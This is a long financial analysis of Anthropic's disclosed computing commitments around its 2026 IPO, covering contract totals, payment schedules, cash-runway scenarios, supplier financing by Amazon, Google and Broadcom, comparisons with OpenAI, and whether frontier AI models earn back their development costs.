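Anthropic left its total commitments blank in the public filing of 26 October, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Fortune published three totals in two days. The lowest was the headline figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Herrera and Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion. Outside Fortune, Mowshowitz and Parekh both gave about $800 billion.

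The filing listed $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of unstarted leases at the end of June, plus about $245 billion from agreements that Anthropic signed or amended later. These figures add up to about $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap, so the total could count some contracts twice.

On 2 November Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion. Rijo reports that the figure covers purchase commitments and leases signed before and after 30 September, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. The amended filing of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

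The total on 2 November was $377 billion higher than in the leaked draft. The known contracts explain part of the increase:

- Larger deals with existing partners: about $60 billion. SpaceX's maximum rose by $36.0 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and Google's by $10.2 billion. Amazon's did not change.
- Lambda and Nscale: up to $79.5 billion.
- Everything else: about $238 billion.

This split assumes that the new total includes the SpaceX, Lambda and Nscale deals at their maximum values and that the Broadcom and AMD deals did not change.

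Much of the last item probably comes from a wider definition. The leaked draft's total covered six partners over a decade, while the later total covers all suppliers and runs to 2045, so it should include data-centre deals Anthropic had already made when the draft leaked. Parekh listed two of these in early September: a $50 billion project with the developer Fluidstack in Texas and New York, and a lease in Kentucky with the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf.

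Agreements signed or amended after June total $245 billion. Even if the leaked draft included none of that amount, they would account for only about two-thirds of the $377 billion increase. The remaining third or so would come mostly from counting older contracts that the draft's total left out, though new deals in the last week of October could reduce that share somewhat.

#### Fortune's $441 billion

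Tully's headline described Anthropic as a thriving business "with a $441 billion asterisk". The $441 billion is lower than the $518 billion because it covers only contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, which Tully put at 70% of the $630 billion. The comparable figure in the leaked draft is $413.7 billion.

The three cloud minimums in the public filing came to $269.4 billion. That leaves about $172 billion of the $441 billion, close to the $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases in the draft. The $441 billion therefore probably covers the same four partners. AIStockWire's own tally came to $441.7 billion.

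The non-cancellable part of the contracts therefore grew by about 7% between the leaked draft and Tully's count. The rest grew by about 80%, from $104.5 billion to $189 billion, so the non-cancellable share fell from 80% to 70%.

#### What the $895.4 billion leaves out

Anthropic's own total includes uncertain deals and omits others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion comes from agreements that Anthropic or the supplier can already terminate, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, sites or permits. Without them, about $682 billion remains, or 76% of the total.

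The $213.8 billion does not appear to include the SpaceX deal, because only $4.3 billion of it falls due within a year and SpaceX would charge more than that in two months. If the $895.4 billion includes the maximum payable under the SpaceX deal, the share Anthropic could not avoid is closer to two-thirds.

Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value, which it leaves out of the total. Most of this money is for Google's TPU chips, due for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Including it would bring the November total above $1 trillion.

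Some obligations have no clear maximum. Anthropic must cover fuel costs at certain gas-fired power plants with no cap. It has also publicly promised to pay for any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

### When the payments fall due

If spread evenly, the leaked commitments would cost Anthropic $51.8 billion a year. Its $20.28 billion of cash at the end of 2025 would have covered less than five months of that. By 30 September 2026 it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for about two and a half years. Most of the increase came from selling shares. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, and the commitments would take 76% of that.

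The actual schedule is much less even. The table uses the totals from 10 November and assumes the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

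The first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and about 80% higher than its annualized computing costs for that quarter. Payments then rise to an average of $117 billion a year, more than twice the $51.8 billion implied by the leaked total.

Companies rarely sign contracts for chips so far ahead, so the drop after 2030 does not mean that Anthropic expects to need less computing. It will need new contracts to replace those that expire, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more capacity than it has signed for.

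Anthropic could also pay later than the schedule suggests. It generally pays suppliers as they deliver capacity, so if a data centre is late, the payment is too. Patience pointed out that Anthropic's first quarterly report as a public company will show how much of the capacity covered by the first year's $70 billion is in service.

### If sales stopped growing

A rough calculation can show how long Anthropic could pay for its computing contracts if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year. Its non-computing costs that quarter, excluding donated shares and pay in shares, were about $4.6 billion, or $18.4 billion a year. The IPO raised about $81.3 billion, bringing its starting cash to $213 billion.

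The table compares two cases. In one, Anthropic keeps every contract. In the other, it leaves the SpaceX deal in mid-2027, and all the conditional contracts fall through.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Keeps every contract | Uses its exits |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $288 billion | $288 billion |
| Computing payments | $452 billion | $280 billion |
| Other cash costs | $78 billion | $78 billion |
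| Cash used | $242 billion | $70 billion |
| Cash left from $213 billion | none; $28 billion short | $143 billion |

If Anthropic kept every contract, it would run out of money around the middle of 2030, or about a year earlier without the IPO. Using its rights to exit contracts would save it about $172 billion by the end of 2030.

The calculation leaves out interest, tax and new borrowing. It also assumes that the schedule includes the full SpaceX deal, that SpaceX payments would otherwise have continued until May 2029, and that the conditional contracts follow the same timetable as the rest after the first year. Anthropic has not published such a timetable, so the second column is especially uncertain.

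Assuming steady sales is pessimistic, because the run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. At that level, with other costs unchanged, Anthropic could keep every contract and still have about $28 billion at the end of 2030. To avoid drawing down its cash between late 2027 and 2030, it would need sales of about $136 billion a year, twice the third-quarter level, or more if its other costs also grew.

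Sales could also fall, in which case Anthropic might resell capacity it did not need, as tenants of data centres often do. This would work well if Anthropic had lost customers to a competitor that was short of computers, but badly if demand for AI had dropped everywhere, because other companies would be trying to sell spare capacity too.

Anthropic would probably try to renegotiate long before it ran out of money. A supplier can insist on payment but, as Zinner points out, a contract does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the cash. According to Sean, Anthropic's $110 billion makes up about 19% of the future business Amazon's cloud division has under contract. Amazon would therefore have a strong reason to accept lower or later payments if Anthropic would otherwise default.

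### Why Anthropic commits early

Anthropic expects computing to stay scarce. In the leaked draft, it told investors that growth in demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". The shortage already affects its customers. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of these limits come from the plan a customer chose, so the survey does not measure the shortage alone.

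Long contracts are also cheaper than the short-term capacity that contributed to the third-quarter loss, and they help suppliers borrow money to build. Global Data Center Hub compares Anthropic to a chain of shops that signs a 20-year lease before a shopping centre exists. The developer uses the lease to get a construction loan. Without a customer's promise to pay, lenders might never finance some of the data centres and power plants.

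Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that if the company orders too little computing, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations, a level it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

This caution left Anthropic unprepared for demand in 2026. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork then surprised the company, The Information reported, and it rushed to sign more deals. By June its purchase commitments had grown almost fivefold and its unstarted leases more than sixfold.

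It is hard to tell whether Anthropic still plans as cautiously as Amodei described. On the figures above, it could survive more than three years without any growth, which suggests it has left itself some margin for error. But much of that margin comes from money raised in the IPO and contracts it can leave, and the payments are highest from late 2027 on.

The main argument against such large commitments, which Herrera and Kahn make, is that Anthropic's costs are fixed while its customers are free to leave. Anthropic acknowledged in the public filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

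The contracts also vary widely in length. Broadcom's equipment leases run for five years, but some power and data-centre arrangements run for 20, with prices that rise every year. Anthropic could still be paying for a building and its electricity after several generations of chips have become obsolete.

Anthropic tries to limit this risk by securing buildings early and choosing most of the chips later. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so Anthropic can fill a new building with whichever offers the best value at the time. This protects it from ordering the wrong chips too soon, but it would still have to pay for a building it did not need.

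The case against the contracts depends mainly on how much Anthropic would lose by waiting. In the first half of 2026 it had too little capacity, and adding computers increased its sales. The benefit was less clear in the third quarter, because computing costs rose faster than sales. If growth picks up again, the contracts will look cheap. If growth stays near the third quarter's pace of about 4.5% a month, sales would still double in about 16 months, roughly when the larger payments begin.

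### How OpenAI's commitments compare

Reuters compared the $518 billion with Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan to build AI data centres. OpenAI expects to share Stargate's costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, while Anthropic's commitments are its own.

AIStockWire's tally of signed contracts is a closer comparison. It leaves out data-centre leases, partly because the same capacity could be counted twice if a company leases a building and resells the capacity as a cloud service.

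| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed computing contracts | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Non-cancellable | $441.7 billion | none identified |
| Partly cancellable | $218 billion | $42.4 billion |
| No published cancellation terms | about $12 billion | $688 billion |

OpenAI's contracts are 9% larger in total than Anthropic's. The two biggest are with Oracle, at about $300 billion, and Microsoft, at $250 billion. Outsiders know far less about OpenAI's contracts because the terms of 94% of them, by value, are unpublished. AIStockWire stresses that this does not mean OpenAI can cancel them. Anthropic seems more firmly committed partly because it has had to describe its contracts in a prospectus.

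The companies' plans through 2030 differ more. OpenAI forecast in 2026 that it would spend about $750 billion on computing by then, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion, according to Parekh. Anthropic's signed commitments for roughly the same period total $451.6 billion. The real gap may be smaller, because OpenAI's forecast can include contracts it has not signed yet and Anthropic will probably sign more.

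OpenAI told investors in April that it aimed to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, measured by the electricity its data centres can draw. In the eleven months to September, Anthropic signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts, on top of the one or two it already had.

OpenAI has committed more relative to its sales. Its contracts are worth about 15 times its annual run rate, which was nearly $50 billion at the end of September, compared with about nine times for Anthropic. OpenAI records some sales net, which makes its ratio higher than it would be under Anthropic's method. Parekh expects OpenAI to go public in 2027, and OpenAI's prospectus should show how much of the $688 billion it could avoid paying.

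## Suppliers that are also shareholders and resellers

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing, own large stakes in it, resell Claude and offer competing models. Critics call parts of this arrangement circular financing. They argue that suppliers give Anthropic money, Anthropic spends it on their products, and everyone's results look better than real demand would justify.

### What each partner does

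| Partner | Money put in or promised | What it sells Anthropic | Resells Claude? | Competes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more promised | Cloud services and its own chips | Yes | Yes, with Nova |
| Google | about $33 billion invested, up to about $10 billion more promised | Cloud services and its TPU chips | Yes | Yes, with Gemini |
| Microsoft | Shares, total unpublished | Cloud services | Yes | Yes |
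| Nvidia | $10 billion at the listing, plus an earlier investment | Chips, mainly through cloud companies | No | Not directly |
| Broadcom | Shares at the listing, and up to $42 billion of rent on credit | Custom chips and network equipment, on lease | No | No |
| SpaceX/xAI | No reported investment | Computing capacity built on Nvidia chips | No | Yes, with Grok |

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the amounts that the two companies have invested. Google held 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, slightly less than Amazon, and neither company's shares carry votes. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's relationships with the two companies fall outside the sections of the prospectus meant to show related parties, because the prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by voting shares.

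Google's total includes $10 billion from a private sale of shares alongside the IPO. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in that sale. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC shared the other $6 billion. The $26 billion, on top of the $81.3 billion from the public offering, would bring Anthropic's starting cash to about $239 billion. If sales stayed flat and Anthropic kept every computing contract, the private sale would cut its shortfall at the end of 2030 from $28 billion to about $2 billion.

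The partners depend on Anthropic to very different degrees. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the average yearly value of each supply contract as a share of the supplier's total revenue. The share was 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, but 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX.

Cloud companies also earn large fees by reselling Claude. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's fees to cloud marketplaces rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales in those months were probably between $7 billion and $8 billion, so the cloud companies kept at least a third of that money. The fees were larger than Anthropic's $2.4 billion cost of revenue, so Anthropic must record at least some of them elsewhere. If it records them all as selling expenses, deducting them would lower its gross margin from 85% to about 69% or less.

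Anthropic warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms and may put their own computing needs first. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she headed the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. These conflicts would exist even if Anthropic sold Claude only to independent customers.

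### One dollar through Amazon

Suppose Amazon buys $1 of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends that dollar on Amazon's cloud.

1. Amazon exchanges $1 of cash for a $1 stake. Neither company records any revenue.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to Amazon for computing, and Amazon reports $1 of revenue. If the service costs Amazon 65 cents to provide, it has in effect paid 65 cents for a $1 stake.
3. Anthropic uses the computing to build Claude and serve customers. At the third quarter's ratio, the dollar brings in $1.72 of revenue, and Amazon keeps part of any sale made through its marketplace.
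4. Other investors later pay more for Anthropic's shares. Amazon raises the value of its stake and reports a gain, but receives no cash.

Only sales of Claude bring in demand from outside the two companies. The money Amazon invests in Anthropic comes back to Amazon as payment for cloud services, although Amazon has to provide the computing. Amazon's gain on its stake reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn rather than what customers are paying now.

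Other investors led the funding rounds that raised the value of Amazon's and Google's stakes. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the February 2026 round at $380 billion, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. The asset manager InterCapital reports that Amazon and Google invested at the same valuation in April, and that Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the $965 billion round in May.

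Amazon's gains on its Anthropic stock have been much larger than its cloud revenue from Anthropic. Its $110 billion contract with Anthropic averages $11 billion a year. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon reported $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic stock. Fortune put Amazon's pre-tax gain on Anthropic at $16.8 billion in the first quarter.

Lichtenberg estimates that Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of about $260 billion at the offering price, on the $51 billion they had invested. That estimate excludes most of Amazon's remaining notes. Some of Amazon's early notes convert at about $2.09 a share, so each dollar it lent on those terms became a claim on about $40 of stock.

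Zinner reports that Anthropic can draw Amazon's remaining $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as it meets capacity milestones in the two companies' commercial agreements. This is the most clearly circular part of the relationship. Google's further financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, which outside customers help to generate.

If any of Amazon's notes are still outstanding at maturity, Amazon can recover the principal by holding back money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, while other lenders would have to wait for Anthropic to pay.

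### Who pays for the Google-designed chips

Anthropic leases many of its TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps develop and supply. In June 2026 a unit of the investment firm Apollo set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction, to buy more than a gigawatt of this equipment. The vehicle borrows from investors to buy racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the rent.

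Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the debt at $34.5 billion, which press reports round to $35 billion. Quartz (2026) gives the same breakdown:

| Debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior notes, A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| Senior notes, A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior notes, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

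If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. Money from a sale would go first to the senior lenders, and Broadcom would cover whatever they were still owed, up to $29 billion. The junior lenders would get only what was left from the sale. The table shows three possible outcomes if the vehicle still owed the full $34.5 billion.

| | Racks sell for $32 billion | Racks sell for $12 billion | Racks are worthless |
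|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom pays | nothing | $18 billion | $29 billion |
| Senior lenders lose | nothing | nothing | $1 billion |
| Junior lenders lose | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The vehicle's shareholders would lose their money in all three cases. Most of the loss would fall on the junior lenders in a mild default and on Broadcom in a severe one. Actual losses should be smaller, because the vehicle borrows in about 16 stages and pays down its debt as rent comes in.

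The companies' own statements support the main points, but no single one covers them all. In a joint announcement with Apollo and Blackstone, Broadcom (2026) identified Anthropic and gave the $35 billion figure but did not mention a guarantee. In its quarterly report, Broadcom disclosed the guarantee, the $29 billion maximum and its options after a default, but referred to Anthropic only as "a customer".

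Quartz reports that Broadcom must cover the senior lenders' full balance, which seems to conflict with the $29 billion limit. Both could be true if Anthropic's rent starts reducing the debt before the vehicle has borrowed the full $30 billion. It is unclear how long the borrowing will take. *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), from Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Apollo, describes the schedule as "multi-year", while Epoch AI expects the borrowing to take little more than a year.

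The guarantee makes the chips cheaper to finance. The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less interest than the junior notes, a saving of up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because A2 lenders are also repaid before junior lenders.

#### Broadcom's growing exposure

A second vehicle followed in October, with $63 billion to finance equipment due from 2027. Broadcom again supports the senior debt, which is about $43.5 billion according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The vehicle is the borrower, although Dina described the plan in September as Broadcom seeking $60 billion in debt. Broadcom owes money only if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment is worth too little to cover the debt.

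The $29 billion limit on the first deal and the $43.5 billion of senior debt in the second add up to a possible bill of $72.5 billion, more than the $66.7 billion Broadcom itself owed in May. The credit-rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk.

Lenders also took more risk in the second deal, with about 31% of the financing having no Broadcom support, compared with 13% in the first. This suggests they had become more willing to rely on Anthropic's rent and the value of the chips.

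Google plays a similar role in financing some of the buildings that will house the chips. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres. They lease these to the developer Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stopped paying rent, Google would cover part of the lenders' losses.

### Is the financing circular?

The charge of circular financing starts from a true claim, that Anthropic's suppliers fund it. Amazon and Google have invested $51 billion and promised up to about $25 billion more.

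Anthropic must spend at least $231 billion with Amazon and Google, about three times everything the two companies have invested in it or promised to invest. Critics argue that Anthropic returns their investments to them by buying their services. Much of the money probably does go back, but it can cover only about a third of the commitment. Anthropic has to find the rest from customers, other investors or lenders.

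This spending also improves the suppliers' results. The effect on Amazon's and Alphabet's revenue is small, but gains on their stakes in Anthropic have added tens of billions of dollars to profits. Anyone valuing either company on its profits should leave those gains out, since they are a poor measure of its cloud or advertising business.

The charge depends most on the claim that Anthropic could not afford the computing without its suppliers' money. This was plausible in 2025, when computing cost more than Anthropic's total revenue, but in the first nine months of 2026 computing cost only about 57% of revenue. The claim could become true again if sales do not keep up with the computing contracts.

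Anthropic's revenue is good evidence of outside demand only if its partners are not the main buyers. PitchBook (2026) described Amazon and Google as Anthropic's "largest revenue counterparties". Amazon and Google fit that description as resellers, but most of the businesses that buy Claude through their marketplaces are separate companies spending their own money.

Anthropic has not published how much Claude its partners buy for themselves, but its customer figures set an upper limit. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the sixth-largest provided at most 5%. Even if the six partners in the first table were the six largest customers, at least 70% of revenue would have come from other companies and individuals. The actual share is probably higher, because the largest customers are likely to include makers of coding tools such as Cursor.

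OpenAI offers a partial comparison. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Microsoft and SoftBank, both investors in OpenAI, provided about 9% of its 2025 revenue. About half of OpenAI's costs that year went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid its investors much more than it received from them in revenue, and the same is probably true of Anthropic.

Customers with no ties to Anthropic's partners can still depend on the AI boom. A start-up that pays for Claude with venture capital may stop paying when its investors stop funding it. Use by large, established companies is better evidence of lasting demand. GIC reported in February that eight of the ten largest US companies by revenue used Claude, but GIC is an investor in Anthropic, and Amazon and Alphabet have both ranked among the ten, which weakens this evidence.

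### Vendor finance and the telecoms crash

Suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products, a practice called vendor finance. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers sometimes guarantee airlines' loans. The practice works well when the product helps the customer earn enough to pay for it. The supplier gains a sale and often knows better than a bank how much a repossessed product would sell for.

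Financing customers worked badly for telecoms equipment makers around 2000. Lucent, Nortel and others lent billions of dollars to new phone and internet companies, which used the money to buy the lenders' equipment. In 1998, for example, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to the wireless company Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. When such customers failed, the equipment makers lost the loans and the future orders.

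Anthropic differs from those companies mainly in having enough customer demand to use what it buys. Many telecoms companies built networks long before they had enough traffic to fill them, and much of the fibre-optic cable lay unused for years. Anthropic has been short of computing capacity for much of 2026. Amazon and Google also made most of their investment in Anthropic through shares or notes that convert into shares. They could lose it all if Anthropic failed, but Anthropic does not have to make the regular repayments that helped bankrupt the telecoms companies.

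Broadcom's position is closer to Lucent's. Anthropic's contract is large compared with Broadcom's revenue, and Broadcom has guaranteed the chip leases and agreed to accept notes instead of cash for rent. It had also committed to buy $128 billion of goods and services, mainly inventory, by 2029. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose orders and have to pay on its guarantees while the racks were selling for very little. Chips are poor security for a loan because newer models can make them obsolete within a few years.

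Broadcom has a profitable business that could absorb losses. It generated $10.5 billion of cash from operations in the quarter to early May 2026. At that rate, the full $29 billion on the first vehicle equals about eight months of operating cash flow, and the $72.5 billion on both equals about 21 months.

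## Whether frontier AI companies can turn a profit

In the long run, Anthropic can pay for its computing contracts only if developing and selling AI models makes money. People disagree about whether it does, partly because they mean different things by profit.

### Four meanings of profit

- A request is profitable if the customer pays more for the answer than the computing behind it costs. Gross margin roughly measures this across all requests.
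- A model is profitable if it earns enough while it is on sale, after the cost of answering requests, to cover what the company spent developing it.
- A year is profitable if revenue exceeds all the company's costs, including work on models it has not released yet.
- The whole investment is profitable if the company eventually earns back everything investors put in, plus a reasonable return.

A company can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. The ride-hailing company Uber had its first profitable year in 2023, but by then had accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses this example but focuses on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish results for individual models, so the study estimates revenue and costs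 for everything the company sold in those four months.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing used to answer requests | $4 billion |
| Other running costs, such as staff and marketing | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release | $5 billion |

OpenAI kept about $2 billion after the cost of answering requests, a gross margin of about 30%. Other running costs used up nearly all of that, before counting any research or the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft. The $2 billion was also much less than the $5 billion spent on development, so by these estimates the model was unprofitable even though OpenAI made money on requests.

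Profit on requests is an average across customers. *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, a 2025 article in Ed Zitron's newsletter, argues that heavy users cost AI companies more than they pay. It cites a user of the coding tool Cursor who spent nearly $4 in a few minutes on a to-do file. In June 2026 the consultancy Forrester still thought AI use was "partially subsidized", and predicted in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that pricing would change once Anthropic had to satisfy public investors. Anthropic's 85% gross margin for the first half of 2026 shows that its customers as a group paid far more than their requests cost, though some heavy subscribers may still have cost more than they paid.

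### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei argues that an AI company can lose more money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In his example, as the blogger Dubach retells it, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. The company still reports a loss because it is already training a successor that costs about ten times as much.

The argument rests on three premises:

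1. Each model earns more than it cost to develop.
2. The next model costs much more, and the company pays for it before it earns anything.
3. Development costs will eventually stop growing so fast.

The table extends the illustration to four years. Each model sells for one year and brings in twice its cost. Training costs rise tenfold each year until the fourth, when they stay the same.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year | Total so far |
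|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | −$8.9 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion | +$1.1 billion |

The company's first profitable year pays for all its earlier losses. But if it had spent $100 billion on another model in the fourth year, it would have lost $80 billion.

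Suppose a model earns *m* times what it cost to develop, and its successor costs *g* times as much. The company's profit or loss for the year is (*m* − *g*) times the cost of the current model. The model is profitable if *m* is greater than 1, but the company makes a profit that year only if *m* is greater than *g*. In Amodei's illustration *m* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the company loses more each year even though every model is profitable.

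The first premise is fragile because the illustration leaves out the cost of answering requests and assumes the model sells well for long enough to bring in the full $200 million. The table starts from a year of steady sales and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | What the model earns | Profit on a $100 million model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | +$100 million |
| Answering requests takes 70% of revenue, as with GPT-5 | $60 million | −$40 million |
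| A competitor's model replaces it after four months | $67 million | −$33 million |
| Price cuts reduce its revenue by 15% a month | $95 million | −$5 million |

The argument also fails if training costs outgrow revenue. Suppose each new model costs ten times as much as the last but brings in only five times as much revenue. If the first model makes a profit of $100 million and the second costs $1 billion and breaks even, the third costs $10 billion and brings in $5 billion. Slowing spending would then limit the losses, but the company would never recover what it spent on the third model.

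### Whether models earn back their cost

GPT-5 earned about $500 million a month after the cost of answering requests. At that rate, it would have taken ten months to cover $5 billion in development costs, but it was OpenAI's leading model for four months.

The result depends on what counts as GPT-5's development. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues counted only the spending from the four months before GPT-5's release, about $5 billion. That figure includes some work that will also help later models but leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 drew on, so it could be too high or too low.

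Free users also reduced GPT-5's earnings. They accounted for nearly half of OpenAI's spending on answering requests in 2025, and OpenAI could reasonably treat that spending as marketing. Excluding it would raise GPT-5's gross profit to about $4 billion.

Anthropic passes the same kind of test. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was about $13.9 billion, while its operating expenses in the previous six months were about $9.4 billion, including many costs unrelated to developing models. Gross profit from the models it sold in early 2026 therefore more than covered their recent development costs.

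This remains true after deducting marketing. Anthropic spent more than $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). That figure probably includes much of what cloud marketplaces keep. Subtracting $3 billion still leaves about $10.9 billion.

Anthropic nevertheless made a small operating loss in those six months, because it was also paying to develop its next models. This is the pattern Amodei described, and the best evidence for his argument so far, but it comes from an exceptional half-year, when sales grew much faster than computing costs.

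Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than its computing costs, while OpenAI's revenue and computing costs have grown at about the same rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows Anthropic's spending on computing growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold, which brought the company close to breaking even. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. When a loss-making company's costs and revenue grow at the same rate, its losses grow at that rate too.

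There is less evidence for the third premise. Anthropic's signed contracts imply computing payments averaging $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, about three times its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. That growth would be far slower than fourfold a year, but only if Anthropic signs few new contracts.

### How long a lead lasts

A company has little time to earn back the cost of a model if competitors quickly match it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months of GPT-5's release, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

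A model's short life matters less if customers stay with the company when it releases a new one, because the company can then spread its research costs over several models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, which suggests that most of its customers moved from one Claude model to the next.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 shows that this can fail. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* ("OpenAI is trapped in growth", 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 had a 5.9% share of API spending (spending by developers who connect their software directly to a model), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Some customers may have kept using GPT-6, in which case OpenAI kept them but lost the benefit of the upgrade.

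Prices for a fixed level of ability also fall quickly. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites a 2025 Epoch AI finding that the median fall was 50-fold a year, with a range from ninefold to 900-fold depending on the task. At the median rate, the price halves about every two months. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when OpenAI released it in early 2023, and developers can now get the same performance on science questions for far less.

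An AI company doesn't have to cut its own prices that fast, because the measure tracks the price of the cheapest model that can do a given task. A customer who only needs to summarise emails can switch to that model, but one who needs a difficult program written may pay more for a better model, even if last year's version costs almost nothing.

Costs fall as well, though probably not as fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones reduce costs further.

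Lower prices can still mean higher revenue if customers buy much more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a "Classic Jevons Paradox", a reference to the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that AI companies can become profitable only if customers' total spending keeps rising, even as the cost of AI falls.

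### Competition from open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers or sell access to it. In August 2026 four of the top five open-weight models came from China, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

Chinese and open-weight models limit how long an American company can charge high prices for a given ability. In January 2026, IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by about seven months. In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The two estimates measure different things, but both suggest that the leading companies have roughly half a year before a cheap alternative appears.

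The research firm Rhodium Group found that most leading Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 to complete a standard task, according to Phoenix's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* ("Seven major Chinese AI companies reach $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue", 2026). The most expensive GPT models cost $1 to $2 per task, and the top Claude models cost $2 to $4.

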